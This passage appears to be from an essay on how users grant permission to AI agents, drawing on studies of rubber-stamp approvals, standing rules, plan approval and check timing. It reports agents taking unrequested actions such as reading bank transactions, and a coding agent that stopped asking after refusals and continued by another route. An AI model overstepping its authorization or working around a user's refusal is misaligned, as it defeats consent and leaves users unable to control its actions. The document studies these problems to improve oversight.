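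Evidence from outside the company also suggests that users often don't look closely at what they approve. Wu and colleagues found that 64% of their respondents often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. People who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do this than those who didn't (70% against 43%), and the difference remained after the researchers accounted for how much people used agents.

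Developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of the old and new code were more careful about four types of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest that a comparison gives people something concrete to check. People don't get that from a prompt to approve running a script called "read_invoices".

### Permission given in advance

Many users write standing rules to avoid permission prompts. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many had allowed every command that starts Python or a similar program for running code. Such a rule matters especially for built capabilities, because an agent can write almost any tool as a Python script and run it without a prompt.

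These users probably didn't mean to approve every tool the agent might write. Someone who has approved the same harmless Python test 20 times may only want to stop approving that test. *Scanning the Harness* (2026) reports unrestricted shell access, or similarly broad permission, in 2.5% of the agent setups examined, and in 12.6% of the 533 setups that included settings or automatic scripts. The paper counts configurations and Anthropic counts users, so their figures don't conflict.

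A better-designed rule might capture what people want more accurately. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people much closer to the accounts clerk. All lived in the United States, and none worked in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 11 of which were required by the day's tasks. Nobody had asked for the other seven, which included buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading the user's bank transactions to help with a trip budget.

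Yan compared three ways of giving permission.

- With approval of each action, 34 participants decided all 18 actions themselves.
- With automated review, a language model let eight actions run and referred the other ten to the 44 participants in this group.
- With standing rules, 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

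The standing rules gave the weakest protection. About 60% of the unrequested actions ran under them, compared with 46% under automated review and 40% under approval of each action. Only the difference from approval of each action remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Most of the problems came from the "ask" option, which participants chose for 114 of their 140 rules. They therefore had to make those decisions during the day, and they approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they saw. For private information, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask" and only ten chose "never", although none of the day's tasks required it. Participants didn't know this when they wrote the rule, so keeping the choice open was reasonable, but it left the decision unmade.

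Before the day began, Yan also recorded participants' answers to short examples, such as an assistant deciding to read private messages that the user hadn't asked it to touch. In 56 cases, someone in the standing-rules group had answered "never" to an example and then received a prompt for the matching action. In 24 of those cases, they approved the action. They may have changed their minds on seeing the details or stopped thinking about it, and the study can't distinguish the two.

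In the automated review, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved nearly half of them. A better detector wouldn't have helped, since the model had already found all seven.

No real money or data was at stake in this study, and the session took about 11 minutes. Participants might have guarded their own bank accounts more carefully. Yan also assigned all of the last participants to the standing-rules group to enlarge it, although the result was similar without them.

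### What a click on "approve" proves

When someone reads an agent's clear request and agrees to it, the agent has express authority, even if the original task didn't cover the action. Yan's participants hadn't asked the assistant to call the airport and confirm their flight, but 88% of those who decided every action approved the call, and many were probably glad of the suggestion. That study uses "overreach" to mean any action that nobody had requested, even if users wanted it.

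The difficulty is knowing whether the person read the request and understood it. One way to measure what a click shows is to compare how often people approve what they asked for with how often they approve what they didn't. If *R* means that an action was part of the request, the ratio is

*P*(approve | *R*) / *P*(approve | not *R*).

In Yan's study, participants who decided on every action approved 94.1% of the required actions and 40.3% of the unrequested ones, a ratio of about 2.3. A ratio of 1 would mean that approval gives no information about whether an action was part of the request. If there was an even chance beforehand that an action was part of the request, approval raises that chance to about 70%.

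Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of dangerous commands. A similar ratio for them divides their approval rate for ordinary commands by their approval rate for dangerous ones. Even if they approved every ordinary command, the ratio would be only 1.16, so an approval would raise an even chance that a command was ordinary to just 54%.

Refusals are much more informative than approvals. Yan's participants refused 5.9% of the required actions and 59.7% of the unrequested ones, a rate about ten times as high. An agent should therefore apply an approval only to the action approved, but consider that a refusal may also cover similar actions. If the clerk refuses one package, for example, the agent has reason to wonder whether the clerk objects to new software in general.

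Agents don't always draw that conclusion. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests from Codex while debugging, and the agent then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let people say whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach. In the invoice example, an agent told "don't install that package" may still write its own text-recognition program, but "don't extract text from these scans" rules that out too.

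Repeated approval creates a similar problem. Under agency law, earlier approvals can give an agent better grounds to infer the next one. But a third of the survey respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and one interviewee said they had stopped reading them because there were too many. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, since the user may only be tired or facing a deadline.

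The test in agency law is what the agent could reasonably believe, and this evidence affects the result. A human assistant who hears "yes" can usually assume the person means it. A developer who knows that users approve 97% of prompts has less excuse for treating each click as a considered decision, particularly when the prompt is a command the user can't read. The user can still fairly bear some responsibility for the click, but a developer who uses it to justify an installation with administrator rights is relying on a check known to fail.

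### Approving a plan that names the tools

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. A plan usually comes before the work starts and describes it in ordinary language, so users have the time and information to object.

The 39% shows that people respond to plans, but not that they would notice an unwanted tool in one. A user might reject a plan because it solves the wrong problem or because they thought of a better design. Nobody seems to have repeated the tester experiment with plans, for instance by adding an unrequested nightly job to an otherwise sensible plan and counting how many people object. Plans probably have an advantage over prompts, but it has not been measured.

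There is better evidence that people want to be consulted before the end of a task. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people use existing agents on five tasks, including turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet and emailing it to a reimbursement office. Seven of the eight disliked having to wait until the end to check the work. When something had gone wrong, they usually went through the agent's steps from the beginning until they found the first mistake.

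The researchers built a model of this behaviour to choose the best moments for a check. If every step succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* steps are all correct is *p*ⁿ. In their shopping task *p* was 0.875 and there were eight steps, so the agent would finish without a mistake only 34% of the time. Less frequent checks interrupt the user less, but a mistake is more likely before the next check, and there are more steps to search and redo. The model works backwards from the last step to find the set of checks with the lowest expected total time.

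Zhou and colleagues then tested the model with 48 people from a university community, using a simulated agent. Tasks took 13.54% less time with intermediate checks than with one check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the intermediate checks. These checks saved about 29% of the time when the agent's mistake came early, but made the task slightly slower when it came late. All the tasks in the time comparison contained a mistake, so the benefit would be smaller with an agent that usually gets things right.

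This study is about catching errors, not getting consent. A check soon after an installation would come soon enough to catch an error but too late to ask permission, since the package has already run. Zhou and colleagues suggest that agents could also present a structured plan before they start, because early mistakes often come from poorly communicated goals. Wu and colleagues likewise recommend confirming the goal and scope first, instead of only asking about individual actions later.

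But a plan made too early could miss the problem, just as questions asked only at the start can. The agent would do better to look at the files first, which nearly all of Salerno's respondents were comfortable with, and then propose a plan. For the clerk, the plan could be short: "I need to write a script in this folder and install a free text-recognition package there. The invoices will stay on this computer, and I'll remove both when the spreadsheet is finished." The agent should also give the package's name and source, for anyone at the company who can check them.

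If the clerk agrees, the package has explicit authorization, because the clerk has accepted a named tool for a stated purpose and period. Even someone who takes the strict view could accept this if the employer allows new software.

A plan that says "I may install other software if necessary" would have the same weakness as Yan's "ask" rules, because the clerk would agree to it without deciding anything. A plan that listed 30 scripts would probably get no more attention than 30 prompts. The agent should name the few additions that bring in outside code, send data elsewhere, need new access rights or outlast the task, and leave out the ten-line script that only counts the files.

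The agent would also have to check with the user again if the plan stopped working. In a survey of developers by Wu and colleagues, 59% of those who had stepped in because an agent changed too much wanted it to check with them when it departed from the original plan, compared with 34% of the others. If the approved package can't read the scans, a second question takes little time to answer, and the clerk is more likely to read it if the agent hasn't already asked about every script.
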